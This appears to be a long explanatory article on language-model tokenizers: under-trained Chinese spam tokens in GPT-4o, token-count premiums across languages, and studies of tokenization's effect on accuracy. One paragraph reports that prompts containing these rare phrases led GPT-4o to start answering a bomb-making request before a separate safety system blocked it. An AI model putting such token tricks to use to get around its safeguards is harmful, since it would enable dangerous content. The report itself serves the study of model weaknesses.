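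English does have something similar in program code, where names often join several words without spaces. GPT-4's vocabulary has a token for "ForCanBeConverted", and Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many strings like it. Thai, like Chinese, has no spaces between words, and *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) found that "today's football analysis" is a single Thai token in GPT-4o's vocabulary. In Hindi and Bengali, which do use spaces, the investor Deedy Das found that the longest tokens were mostly words from the news. Das attributes this to the kind of websites those languages have, but the spaces are probably part of the reason too.

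### From a frequent phrase to an under-trained token

Developers usually build the tokenizer early and keep filtering the model's training text afterwards. Suppose a spam filter removes 999 of the thousand pages with the gambling name. The name now occurs 67 times, while the ordinary phrase still occurs about 50,000 times. The name keeps its token because the vocabulary is already fixed.

Land and Bartolo call a token *under-trained* if it appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. A token's vector starts out as random numbers, and training gives it a meaning only when the token appears in the text. If the token hardly ever appears, its vector stays close to its starting value, or shrinks towards zero because many training methods steadily reduce all of a model's numbers a little. The model also learns not to write the token, because training lowers its probability whenever a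 different token comes next in the text.

If the Chinese phrase for "win the lottery every day" is a single token, the model can't use the individual characters in it. The model receives one nearly meaningless vector for the whole phrase, even though it may have learned useful vectors for the Chinese words for "every day" and "lottery".

Some tokens are under-trained even when the tokenizer and the model learn from the same text. Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. For example, GPT-4o's vocabulary contains the name of a Japanese pornographic actress and three fragments of it. When the full name appears, the tokenizer uses the full-name token, so the fragment tokens almost never appear in the tokenized text.

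### How to detect under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo search for these tokens in the model's own numbers. Most models have two vectors for each token, one for reading it and one for predicting it. If the reading vector is very short, the token has probably had little training. For the predicting vectors, Land and Bartolo start with tokens that the model can't have seen, such as entries reserved for future use, and average their vectors to get a reference vector $u$. They then measure how far the direction of each token's vector $E_i$ differs from it:

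$$d_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

A distance near 0 means the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as those of unseen tokens. Finally, they take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and ask the model to repeat each one. If the token's probability stays below 1% across several prompts, they count it as confirmed.

Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. The measures closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed the repetition test, and 175 of those were among the 993 that the method had ranked as most suspicious.

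Every model they examined had such tokens, typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. Models that reused another developer's tokenizer but were trained on different text were among the worst. GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on the same collection of text as its tokenizer and had 10 confirmed tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had 178. The two models differ in other ways, so the text may not explain the whole difference, but the same pattern appears in models that use GPT-2's tokenizer. The larger of two GPT-2 models had 67 confirmed tokens, while GPT-J, which another group trained on different text, had 200. One of the 200 was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became famous for making ChatGPT give bizarre answers.

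OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights, so Land and Bartolo could only test it by asking it to repeat strings. The strings it had trouble repeating included tokens that apparently came from Chinese advertisements, such as the name of a lottery app.

### What the models did with the phrases

Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain "WeChat official account: win the lottery every day". It replied as if the phrase were slang for faking transactions or laundering money on WeChat. When they asked for a sentence containing it, GPT-4o wrote about learning new vocabulary.

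Zhang and colleagues tested ten OpenAI models on the polluted phrases and on normal Chinese phrases from the same vocabulary. The models had to explain each phrase and repeat it exactly. GPT-4 Turbo served as a comparison because its older vocabulary lacks the spam tokens.

| Model | Explain normal (%) | Explain polluted (%) | Repeat normal (%) | Repeat polluted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
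| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo repeated every phrase, but it was also 13.9 points worse at explaining the polluted phrases than the others. Some of them are obscure, so their tokens can't have caused all of GPT-4o's 44-point drop. Repetition is the better test because a model can repeat a phrase without knowing what it means.

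Yang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the long tokens within one model. They chose 166 Chinese tokens of different lengths and asked GPT-4o to write a sentence containing each one. Then they split the same phrases into ordinary words, separated so that the tokenizer couldn't use the long token, and asked again. GPT-4o included the whole phrase in 45% of its sentences in the first test and all the separate words in 84% in the second. The second task is easier because the words may appear in any order, but GPT-4 improved by only 10 points. Most of GPT-4o's improvement therefore seems to come from avoiding the long token.

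Researchers disagree about why the tokens work so badly. Land thinks they were rare in the model's training data because that data was cleaner than the tokenizer's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they were common in the pretraining data, mostly in lists of other spam, but almost absent from later training data. That would explain why the models tend to answer one spam phrase with another, which they couldn't do if they had never been trained on the token.

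OpenAI's open model gpt-oss gives some support to Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI states that the model's tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, and the model's weights are public. Finke found about 936 tokens with very short vectors, which were reserved entries and unused bytes. The Chinese spam phrases had some of the longest vectors outside English, so they had evidently received some training, although a commenter on Finke's post warns that many factors affect a vector's length. OpenAI hasn't published the training text that could settle the question.

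### Later models and other developers

OpenAI kept GPT-4o's vocabulary for years. Zhang and colleagues list it for o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer* (Yesilyurt, 2026) lists it for GPT-5. Finke asked GPT-5 to translate about 50 Chinese tokens, mostly spam, and to name their language, testing each token four times. GPT-5 was right every time for 18 tokens and wrong every time for 19. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, was always right, so a good model can translate these phrases. Newer OpenAI models might do better, either because they know more or because they have a different vocabulary.

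Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to find polluted phrases in other vocabularies. The table covers models up to mid-2025, and its first column is calculated from the researchers' counts and percentages.

| Vocabulary | Entries with 3+ Chinese characters (approx.) | Polluted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,660 | 773 | 46.6 |
| BLOOM | 7,000 | 118 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2 to 3 | 4,800 | 48 | 1.0 |
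| GLM-4 | 7,600 | 19 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10,000 | 17 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 | 100 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1,250 | 1 | 0.08 |

A vocabulary can have many long Chinese tokens with little spam. Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, and their vocabularies have several times as many long Chinese entries as GPT-4o's but far fewer polluted ones. Even their small counts are probably too high, since the phrases counted as polluted include "sexual disease" and "play game" for DeepSeek and a recipe line about heating vegetable oil in a wok for GLM-4.

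GPT-4's vocabulary has no polluted entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training text may have been clean, but the vocabulary may simply have had no room for long phrases. An analysis on GitHub counted only 867 Chinese, Japanese and Korean tokens among the vocabulary's 100,000, so merging would have stopped before it reached most phrases, ordinary or spam.

A vocabulary without spam can still have many under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 2,450 of them in Qwen1.5-32B, including archaic Chinese characters and code fragments from GPT-4's tokenizer, which Qwen's developers had extended.

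### What it means for Chinese users

The spam tokens have little practical effect on most Chinese speakers. People rarely type them, and GPT-4o explained normal Chinese phrases about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did. The new tokenizer also saved users money. Chinese text takes 1.4 times fewer tokens than before, according to the release figures Yao quotes in a blog post.

The 773 entries take up only about 0.4% of the whole vocabulary, but they could have gone to phrases that people use. The polite word for "hello", 您好, is entry 188,633 of about 200,000, so it was nearly left out. The actress's name is entry 185,946. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the name is 2.6 times as frequent as the greeting in the training text, but this looks too high, because byte-pair encoding adds frequent strings first and two entries so close together must have had similar counts.

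People who deal with spam face a more serious problem. A model may misread the words it needs to classify gambling advertisements for a moderator, or to tell someone whether a message their parents received is a scam. A page that spammers have hijacked could also confuse a model summarising the news.

The tokens can also weaken a model's safeguards. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4o would start to answer a request for bomb-making instructions after a prompt with these rare phrases, though a separate safety system blocked the answer before it was complete. Anyone can paste the Chinese phrases into a prompt in any language, so the risk isn't limited to Chinese users.

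Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer on text that is representative of the model's training text and preparing both the same way. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count. With a limit of one per document, the thousand spam pages would contribute 1,000 occurrences instead of 67,000, and the phrase that 50,000 people wrote would have a much higher count.

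## Token counts and accuracy gaps across languages

GPT-4o's vocabulary contains spam tokens, but it also reduced the number of tokens needed for ordinary Chinese text. Most languages still need more tokens than English for the same content, and models tend to answer less accurately in them. Researchers can measure the extra tokens precisely, but it is much harder to find out whether they cause the wrong answers.

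### How large the premiums are now

In September 2026 the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR) published *The Tokenizer Tax*. *Introducing CLEAR* (2026), by the translation company LILT, describes the coalition as an interdisciplinary group that wants AI systems to represent neglected languages better. One sentence in the report takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, so its premium is 2 in Malayalam and 6 in Amharic.

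CLEAR tested 200 languages, and in one model the highest token count was 17 times the lowest, according to IT之家's Chinese news story *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026). Press accounts disagree on the range among the 20 languages most common online. IT之家 reports that the highest token count among these is 1.5 to 5 times the lowest.

Camara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, ran 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages through seven tokenizers released in 2023 and 2024. Camara corrected for the fact that some tokenizers replace text they can't represent with a single "unknown" token, which makes a language appear to need few tokens when the model can't read it at all. Amharic had a token premium of 10 in older tokenizers and 6.8 in the newest commercial one.

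Even languages with a lot of digital text need more tokens than English. In *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) sent 3,000 sentences in five languages to twelve new models from nine developers and counted the billed tokens.

| Language | Premium over English | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 1.32–1.68 | Silfverström, twelve models |
| Finnish | up to 2 | Silfverström, twelve models |
| Indigenous South American languages | 1.6–2.7 | Camara, tokenizers built for worldwide use |
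| Malayalam | 2 | CLEAR, one sentence |
| Amharic | 6 | CLEAR, one sentence |
| Amharic | 6.8 | Camara, newest commercial tokenizer |

Swedish text does take more tokens than equivalent English text, but Silfverström's single-word example illustrates this poorly. GPT-6.1's tokenizer encodes "meeting" as one token and *mötet* as two, "mö" and "tet". But *mötet* means "the meeting", which is probably also two tokens in English.

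### Length, bytes and merges

Some languages need more tokens than others for the same content, and a small share of the tokenizer's training text can't be the only reason. For *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025), researchers built about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each for a single language, so none had to share its vocabulary with English. Token counts for the same content still varied widely across languages when the researchers controlled for vocabulary size and for the amount and content of the training text.

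A premium is the product of three ratios. If a text has $C$ characters, an average of $b$ bytes per character and an average of $k$ bytes per token, it has $Cb/k$ tokens. For a language $L$ and English $E$, this gives

$$\text{token premium} = \frac{C_L}{C_E} \times \frac{b_L}{b_E} \times \frac{k_E}{k_L}$$

The first ratio is wordiness, or how many characters the translation takes. The second depends on how UTF-8 encodes the script, and the third on how many merges the tokenizer has for the language. Suppose a tokenizer has a token for "tea" but no merges that apply to the Turkish or Amharic word:

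| Word | Characters | Bytes per character | Bytes per token | Tokens | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| çay (Turkish) | 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 4 | 1 × 1.33 × 3 = 4 |
| ሻይ (Amharic) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.67 × 3 × 3 = 6 |

The Amharic word is shorter than the English one because each character stands for a consonant and its vowel. It still takes many more tokens because each character is three bytes long and the tokenizer makes each byte a separate token.

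The first two ratios together make up the *byte premium*, which no choice of merges can change. *Explaining and Mitigating* cites byte premiums of 3.51 for Burmese, 3.64 for Dzongkha and 3.94 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. A model that processes single bytes, such as Google's ByT5, therefore still needs longer sequences for some languages than for others to represent the same content.

The formula also gives a rough ceiling on the premium. An English token covers about four bytes on average, so if a tokenizer had no merges for Shan, the premium would be about 3.94 × 4, or 16. CLEAR's 17-fold range is close to this, so the tokenizer may split the languages with the highest premiums almost byte by byte.

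Only a few Swedish letters, such as "å", "ä" and "ö", take two bytes, so encoding explains very little of the Swedish premium. Most of it must come from missing merges or longer text. A language can also have few useful merges because of how it forms or spaces its words. Turkish builds many forms from one noun, so each form is rarer than a single unchanging noun would be. Vietnamese puts a space between syllables, so even a common word like *sinh viên* ("student") usually can't become one token.

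### Merges from related languages

Asturian, a Romance language of northern Spain, has few speakers and doesn't appear in Common Crawl's data, but CLEAR found that it needs relatively few tokens. IT之家 attributes this to its Latin alphabet and to related languages that the data does cover, such as Italian. The Asturian word for "house" is *casa*, as in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so a tokenizer may have a token for it without having seen any Asturian. It is less likely to have one for *nueche* ("night"), because the Spanish word is *noche*.

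Saying that Asturian "doesn't appear" may be too strong, since Common Crawl's language detector could easily count Asturian pages as Spanish. Still, Asturian shows that a language's own share of the tokenizer's training text can be a poor guide to its token premium. The premium depends on how often the language's strings occur anywhere in that text, including in other languages.

Camara found something similar with a vocabulary built from Portuguese. For 11 of 13 languages of the Global South written in Latin script, it gave a lower premium than any of the worldwide tokenizers. The reduction was about 24% for Guarani and Quechua, which are unrelated to Portuguese but have borrowed many words from Spanish, which may help. But the premium is a ratio to the English token count, and a Portuguese vocabulary probably splits English into more tokens. If so, part of the 24% comes from a higher English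 count rather than a lower Guarani one. Comparing the Guarani token counts themselves would settle this.

### Empires and 45 scripts

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) looks much further back for the origin of the inequality. The study ran translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Bible, in 45 scripts, through four tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. Tokens per character varied by a factor of 31.7.

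This per-character number isn't comparable with CLEAR's 17, which is for whole texts. Counting per character leaves out the first ratio in the formula, so it overstates the disadvantage of scripts like Amharic's. A Chinese character also carries far more content than a Latin letter.

For an alphabet, the two ways of counting give closer results. Two teenagers in Guinea invented the Adlam alphabet in the 1980s to write Fulani, and Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, added it in 2016. Each Adlam letter takes four bytes, and Fukui reports that the major tokenizers all split the letters into bytes, so each letter becomes four tokens. An English token covers about four letters. If Fulani and English texts have about the same number of letters, the premium should therefore be about 4 × 4, or 16. Fukui estimates roughly 20.

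Fukui argues that imperial conquest left certain scripts with fewer users, who wrote less web text, so tokenizers learned fewer merges for those scripts. To test this, Fukui used a *mediation analysis*, which splits the link between conquest and token counts into an indirect part, through speakers and web text, and a direct part, which is the remainder. The direct effect was −0.22 (p = 0.39), so Fukui couldn't distinguish it from zero. This is consistent with conquest affecting token counts only through population and web text.

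With only 45 scripts, though, the test has little power. A coefficient of −0.22 with that p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.7 to +0.3, so the direct effect could still be sizeable. The more conservative of Fukui's intervals for the *indirect* effect also just touches zero, and Fukui calls the evidence for mediation suggestive.

History could also plausibly affect token counts through character encoding rather than web text, a path the chain omits. English letters take one byte in UTF-8 because it extends ASCII, which American engineers designed. Adlam letters take four because Unicode added them late, after most of the shorter codes had gone to other scripts.

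The last step, from the amount of digital text in a script to its token counts, has better support. Fukui measured a script's digital presence by its Wikipedia articles and its volume in a web corpus, and adding this measure explained another 36.6% of the variation in token counts. Chinese also shows that enough text can make up for a long encoding, since its characters take three bytes each but have many merges.

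### Money, waiting time and room in the context window

Providers charge by the token, so users of languages that need more tokens pay more for the same service. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) analysed this problem. At the time, GPT-4's tokenizer used about three times as many tokens for Arabic as for English. If a language needs 6.8 times as many tokens as English, a job that costs $100 in English costs $680 in that language.

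CLEAR's report compares a start-up in Bangalore with a competitor in Austin that pays less for each prompt and answer. The difference depends on language, not location, so a Bangalore company whose customers write in English pays the same as the Austin company.

An answer with more tokens also takes longer to write and fills more of the *context window*, the limited number of tokens that a model can process at once. At a premium of 6.8, Amharic text that fills a window of 128,000 tokens would take up only about 19,000 tokens in English.

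Pratyush Choudhury, a co-founder of the Indian investment fund Activate AI, gives the example of an AI tutor, which has to remember a student's past mistakes and the explanations they have already heard. If that history fills the context window sooner in one language, students get worse teaching in that language. Dheemanth Reddy, the head of Maya Research, expects the price difference to matter less because tokens are quickly getting cheaper, but lower prices won't enlarge the context window.

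### Fertility and accuracy in African languages

Filling the context window can make answers worse, but most test questions are far too short to fill it. It is harder to tell whether a model answers a short question less accurately because the tokenizer splits it into more tokens.

In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on five subjects from AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in 16 African languages. Higher fertility (more tokens per word) predicted lower accuracy in every model and every subject. Models trained to reason before answering did better in both high- and low-resource languages, and their accuracy gaps between languages were smaller than those of earlier models.

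Models tend to be less accurate in languages with higher fertility, meaning more tokens per word. The extra tokens may lower accuracy, but the link could also exist without any such effect, because high-fertility languages usually have little training text. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare languages that differ in fertility but not in other relevant ways.

### The DEPART model

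The most thorough attempt to do this statistically comes from Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*. They tested seven open models with about 3.5 to 122 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Nine benchmarks measure understanding and knowledge, and six measure reasoning. Their starting point treats $y_{m,t,\ell}$, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $t$ in language $\ell$, as a sum:

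$$y_{m,t,\ell} = c + q_m + d_t + \alpha_\ell + e_{m,t,\ell}$$

Here $c$ is the overall baseline, $q_m$ is how good the model is, $d_t$ is how easy the benchmark is, $\alpha_\ell$ is how well models do in the language, and $e$ is whatever remains. Suppose the baseline is 55%, the benchmark is 10 points easier than average, the model is 12 points better than average, and models do 8 points worse in Swahili. The predicted score is then 69%. If the model actually gets 70%, $e$ is one point.

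The standard deviation of $\alpha_\ell$, written $\sigma_\alpha$, measures the gap between languages. It was 7.8 points for understanding and 8.8 for reasoning.

Uppadhyay and colleagues then added facts about each language: its script, its family, how far it is from English in grammar, sound and geography, and its *resource class*, a rating from 1 to 5 for how much text, labelled data and software exists for it. If these facts predict which languages do badly, less variation remains for $\alpha_\ell$ to absorb. The share they explain is

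$$R^2_{\text{ling}} = 1 - \frac{\left[\sigma_\alpha^{(\text{lang})}\right]^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2}$$

where $\sigma_\alpha^{(\text{lang})}$ is the standard deviation left over. For understanding, it fell from 7.8 to 3.5 points, and for reasoning, from 8.8 to 2.1. The researchers' estimates of the share explained are 79% and 92%, with 90% intervals of 57–93% and 73–99%.

The 79% and 92% figures don't measure the effect of tokenizers, because fertility wasn't yet in the statistical model. The discussion in *DEPART* also attributes part of both figures to similarity to English inside the language model, but that measure was added only at the next stage.

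The 92% "explained" may also overstate how well one could predict results for a new language. The glossary lists about 18 scripts and 19 language families for the understanding tests, though another passage describes a coarser grouping. With that many categories for 63 languages, some must contain only one or two languages. If Greek is the only language in Greek script, the script category is just another name for Greek and can absorb whatever makes Greek scores unusual. Uppadhyay and colleagues had this problem in a separate analysis of translation and summarisation, where nine of ten scripts had a single language and the calculation failed.

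### Similarity to English and the coefficient on fertility

The full model adds fertility and a measure of how similarly a language model represents a given language and English internally. Both depend on the language model as well as the language. To measure the similarity, the researchers gave each language model the same sentences in both languages, averaged the vectors from its middle layer and compared the patterns. Similarity is high if sentences with similar vectors in English also have similar vectors in the other language.

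$$y_{m,t,\ell} = c + q_m + d_t + \alpha_\ell + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + r_m F_{m,\ell} + g_{m,\ell} + h_{t,\ell} + n_{m,t} + e_{m,t,\ell}$$

The sum multiplies each measured feature $x_i$ by its average effect $\beta_i$ and adds the results. The terms $g$, $h$ and $n$ allow for particular combinations, such as a model that is unusually good at Hindi. $F$ is fertility, and $r_m$ is how much its effect in one model differs from the average. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a feature rises by one standard deviation, with 90% intervals in brackets.

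| Feature | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to English | +6.5 (5.1 to 7.9) | +9.4 (7.4 to 11.6) |
| Resource class | +2.2 (−0.5 to 5.0) | +3.7 (0.2 to 7.0) |
| Fertility | −2.1 (−5.0 to 0.5) | −5.1 (−11.2 to 0.7) |
| Grammatical distance from English | −1.2 (−4.5 to 2.0) | +2.5 (−1.5 to 7.0) |

Similarity to English is the strongest predictor in both groups. The intervals for fertility barely include zero, and for reasoning, the fertility estimate is larger than the resource class estimate. The data are compatible with no average effect or with a loss of 11 points, so they do not show that fertility is harmless.

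The effect of fertility on reasoning scores also differed between models, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. This variation accounts for 12.1% of the variance in reasoning scores, compared with 1.4% for understanding. The average estimate for reasoning is −5.1 points, although Uppadhyay and colleagues say that opposing effects in different models cancel out to zero. If the effects follow a bell curve with this average and standard deviation, extra tokens would be associated with lower accuracy in about four models out of five.

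The researchers' measure of fertility is also a problem. They count words by the spaces between them, but Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a whole sentence can count as one "word" of dozens of tokens. Chinese would then have a far higher fertility than Amharic, even though it needs far fewer tokens for the same content and models perform much better in it. Unless the researchers split such text into words first, this could hide part of a real effect. Using the token premium would have avoided the problem.

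### Models that share a tokenizer

The seven models include two pairs in which both models use the same tokenizer. Comparison within each pair is simpler because every sentence has the same number of tokens for both models. The table shows average accuracy in the lowest and highest resource classes.

| Model | Lowest class (%) | Highest class (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 36.1 | 73.5 | 37.4 |
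| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 51.3 | 80.6 | 29.3 |
| Sarvam, 30 billion | 24.4 | 44.8 | 20.4 |
| Sarvam, 105 billion | 51.4 | 74.7 | 23.3 |

In the lowest class, the larger Qwen model scores 15 points higher than the smaller one, and the larger Sarvam model scores 27 points higher. A high token count therefore doesn't prevent accuracy from improving. But the gap between classes remains in both larger models and is slightly wider in Sarvam's, so the tokenizer could still cause some of it. The highest and lowest classes don't appear in exactly the same benchmarks, so the size of each gap is less certain than the improvement within a class.

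After accounting for all these features, 6.9% of the variance in understanding and 9.4% in reasoning still came from particular models doing unexpectedly well or badly in particular languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues think undisclosed choices about pretraining text almost certainly caused this. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no data on that text to test it.

### Why regression can't settle the matter

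Fertility is itself partly a product of how much text a language has, since frequent strings get merges. Suppose that accuracy depends *only* on model-data share, and that tokenizer share is always the same as model-data share. Four invented languages might then look like this:

| Share of text (%) | Fertility | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 80 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 50 |

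Three quite different equations fit these numbers perfectly:

$$\text{accuracy} = 70 + 10\log_{10}(\text{share})$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 110 - 20 \times \text{fertility}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 90 + 5\log_{10}(\text{share}) - 10 \times \text{fertility}$$

The first equation is true by assumption. In the second, fertility causes the entire accuracy gap, and in the third, both factors contribute. No statistical method can distinguish between the equations using this evidence, and adding more languages with the same pattern wouldn't help.

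Across real languages, tokens per word and the amount of training text are not perfectly correlated, which gives a regression some variation for estimating their separate effects. Asturian has few tokens per word for a language with so little text of its own, and a developer who reuses another company's tokenizer can train on a very different mixture of languages. But Asturian needs few tokens because it resembles Spanish and Italian, and a model can also use what it has learned from those languages to understand Asturian. Good results in Asturian could come from either the low token count or this transfer.

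The measure of data has to be accurate, too. *DEPART* uses a resource class with five levels because developers rarely publish their models' language shares. Two languages in the same class might make up 1% and 0.3% of the text, and the second will probably have higher fertility and lower accuracy. Since their classes are equal, the regression can only attribute the difference in accuracy to fertility or some other feature, even if the amount of text caused all of it.

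Controlling for similarity to English can cause the opposite error. A model probably represents a language more like English as it learns the language better, so similarity is partly a result of training. If excessive splitting makes a language harder to learn, it would lower similarity, which would in turn lower accuracy. Holding similarity constant would then hide some of the harm the researchers are trying to measure. They saw this with resource class, whose coefficient rose from 2.2 to 3.8 points for understanding and from 3.7 to 5.7 for reasoning when they left out the two measures that depend on the model.

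The fertility coefficient could be too large because the measure of training data is crude, or too small because the regression controls for a consequence of tokenization. Uppadhyay and colleagues call their analysis observational and say that causal claims would need controlled training experiments.

### Languages with complex words

Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian build long words from many parts, and language models have often predicted them less well than English. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2025), Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen compared three possible explanations: whether token boundaries match the meaningful parts of words, how well the tokenizer compresses the language, and how much training text there is.

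They found no evidence for the first explanation and some for the second. But the gap shrank most when the languages had equal amounts of training text, provided that the researchers adjusted the amounts for byte premiums. Burmese has a byte premium of 3.51, so a gigabyte of Burmese has only about as much content as 285 megabytes of English. A study that used a gigabyte of each without adjusting would make Burmese look hard to learn because the model was trained on less Burmese content.

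Arnett and Bergen conclude that differences in the amount of data explain the gap, and that complex words don't make a language inherently harder for a model. Their study is stronger evidence than *DEPART* that data is important, because it compares models trained on known amounts of text. It doesn't rule out an effect of the tokenizer, though, since they found some sign that compression matters. They also measured how well models predict text, and a model could predict Turkish well but reason badly in it.

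### Expensive text and biased answers

Neither a high token premium nor a low score shows that a model favours one culture over another. Many of the benchmarks in *DEPART* use the same questions in every language. If a model solves an arithmetic problem in English but not in Telugu, Telugu speakers get worse service, but the error isn't evidence of which dishes or names the model favours. A few benchmarks, such as INCLUDE, test regional knowledge, but *DEPART* pools their results with the rest.

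A low token count doesn't guarantee good answers about a culture. English has the lowest token counts, but when OLMo was asked in English about a Trinidadian neighbour's dinner, most of its answers were still generic food.

A high token count can indirectly affect what a model says, for instance when an application drops a student's older messages to save space. But some errors about cultures are unrelated to how the tokenizer splits their writing. Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write Adlam from right to left. The questions were in English, so the models needed to process only each script's English name, not its letters.

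The four models tended to make mistakes on the same kinds of question, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.98. On 172 questions, all four gave the same wrong answer. Because the models come from four companies and use different tokenizers, Fukui attributes the shared errors to their training text. However, the correlations are based on only ten kinds of question, and 75 of the 172 shared errors concern whether people use a script for religion. People have written religious texts in many scripts, so some of those "errors" may reflect what Fukui's database counts as religious use.

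## What changes when a word has its own token

Languages with more training text usually need fewer tokens, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two by comparing languages. Comparing strings within one vocabulary avoids this problem. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much having a token for a string of characters raises the probability a model assigns to that string.

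Directly comparing words that have their own token with words that don't would be misleading. "Hello" probably has its own token in an English vocabulary, while "appoggiatura", a musical ornament, probably doesn't. But "hello" would be easier for a model to predict even without its own token, because it appears far more often in the training data.

Splitting "hello" into "he" and "llo" by hand doesn't reliably show what difference the token makes. The model saw the word as one token throughout its training, so it may do badly with the pieces because they are unfamiliar. Training two models for every word, one with the token and one without, would avoid this problem but cost far too much.

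### The same word with and without a token

Lesci and colleagues use *tokenization bias* for the effect that any property of a tokenizer has on how well a model predicts a string. The property they study is whether the vocabulary contains the string. For a string $v$, the effect is

$$\psi_v = Y_1(v) - Y_0(v)$$

$Y_1(v)$ is the average log-probability that the model gives the string, across the contexts where it occurs, if the tokenizer has a token for it. $Y_0(v)$ is the same average if the tokenizer splits the string, so that its probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the *nat*, and a difference of 1 nat means one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

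This is a very small tokenizer design effect, in which the vocabulary has just one entry more or less.

Lesci and colleagues prove that the effect would be zero in a perfect model, one that gives every string its true probability. Suppose that after "She filled the", the next word is "teapot" 1% of the time. A perfect model with a token for "teapot" gives it 1%. If the tokenizer splits the word into "tea" and "pot", a perfect model still arrives at 1%, but a real one may not:

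| Model | "tea" | "pot" after "tea" | "teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Imperfect | 1.5% | 40% | 0.6% |

If the imperfect model would have given "teapot" a probability of 1% as a single token, the effect of splitting it is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. Splitting the word requires two predictions, and errors in either can lower the word's probability.

At the other extreme, a model that has learned nothing gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a string with its own token gets a probability of 1/32,000, while a string of two tokens gets (1/32,000)². The effect is then ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats, a large initial advantage that training has to overcome.

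Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that the same head start affects bits per byte. They calculated scores for models that give every token equal probability, and on English web text the best score came with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Although these models had learned nothing, their tokenizers' vocabularies already contained common strings. Bits per byte corrects for the number of tokens in a text, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

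Splitting a word into several tokens also makes it harder for a model to process. According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), the model has to rebuild the word's meaning from its parts, a process called detokenization. If "teapot" is split into "tea" and "pot", for example, the model has to combine them to represent a container rather than the drink.

### Comparing strings on either side of a cutoff

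Lesci and colleagues estimated the effect without training a model for each word. They used a *regression discontinuity design*, a method from a 1960 paper in educational psychology. Suppose everyone who scores at least 80 on an exam gets a scholarship. Students who scored 79 and 80 are probably very similar, so if those with 80 do much better later, the scholarship is the likely reason.

A vocabulary has a cutoff because byte-pair encoding adds tokens in a fixed order and stops at a chosen size. With a limit of 32,000 merges, the 32,000th string gets a token and the 32,001st doesn't, although their counts may be almost identical. The limit is arbitrary in that developers set it in advance, without considering how well a model will predict the strings on either side.

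The procedure has four steps:

1. Build a vocabulary of 320,000 tokens and record the order in which the algorithm added them.
2. Cut the list at 32,000 and train a model with the shorter vocabulary.
3. Measure the average log-probability that the model gives to each string in new text, including strings that narrowly missed getting a token.
4. Take a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff and fit a line that can jump at the cutoff.

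The equation for the last step is

$$Y(v) = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{r_v}{1000} + \psi W_v + \eta_v$$

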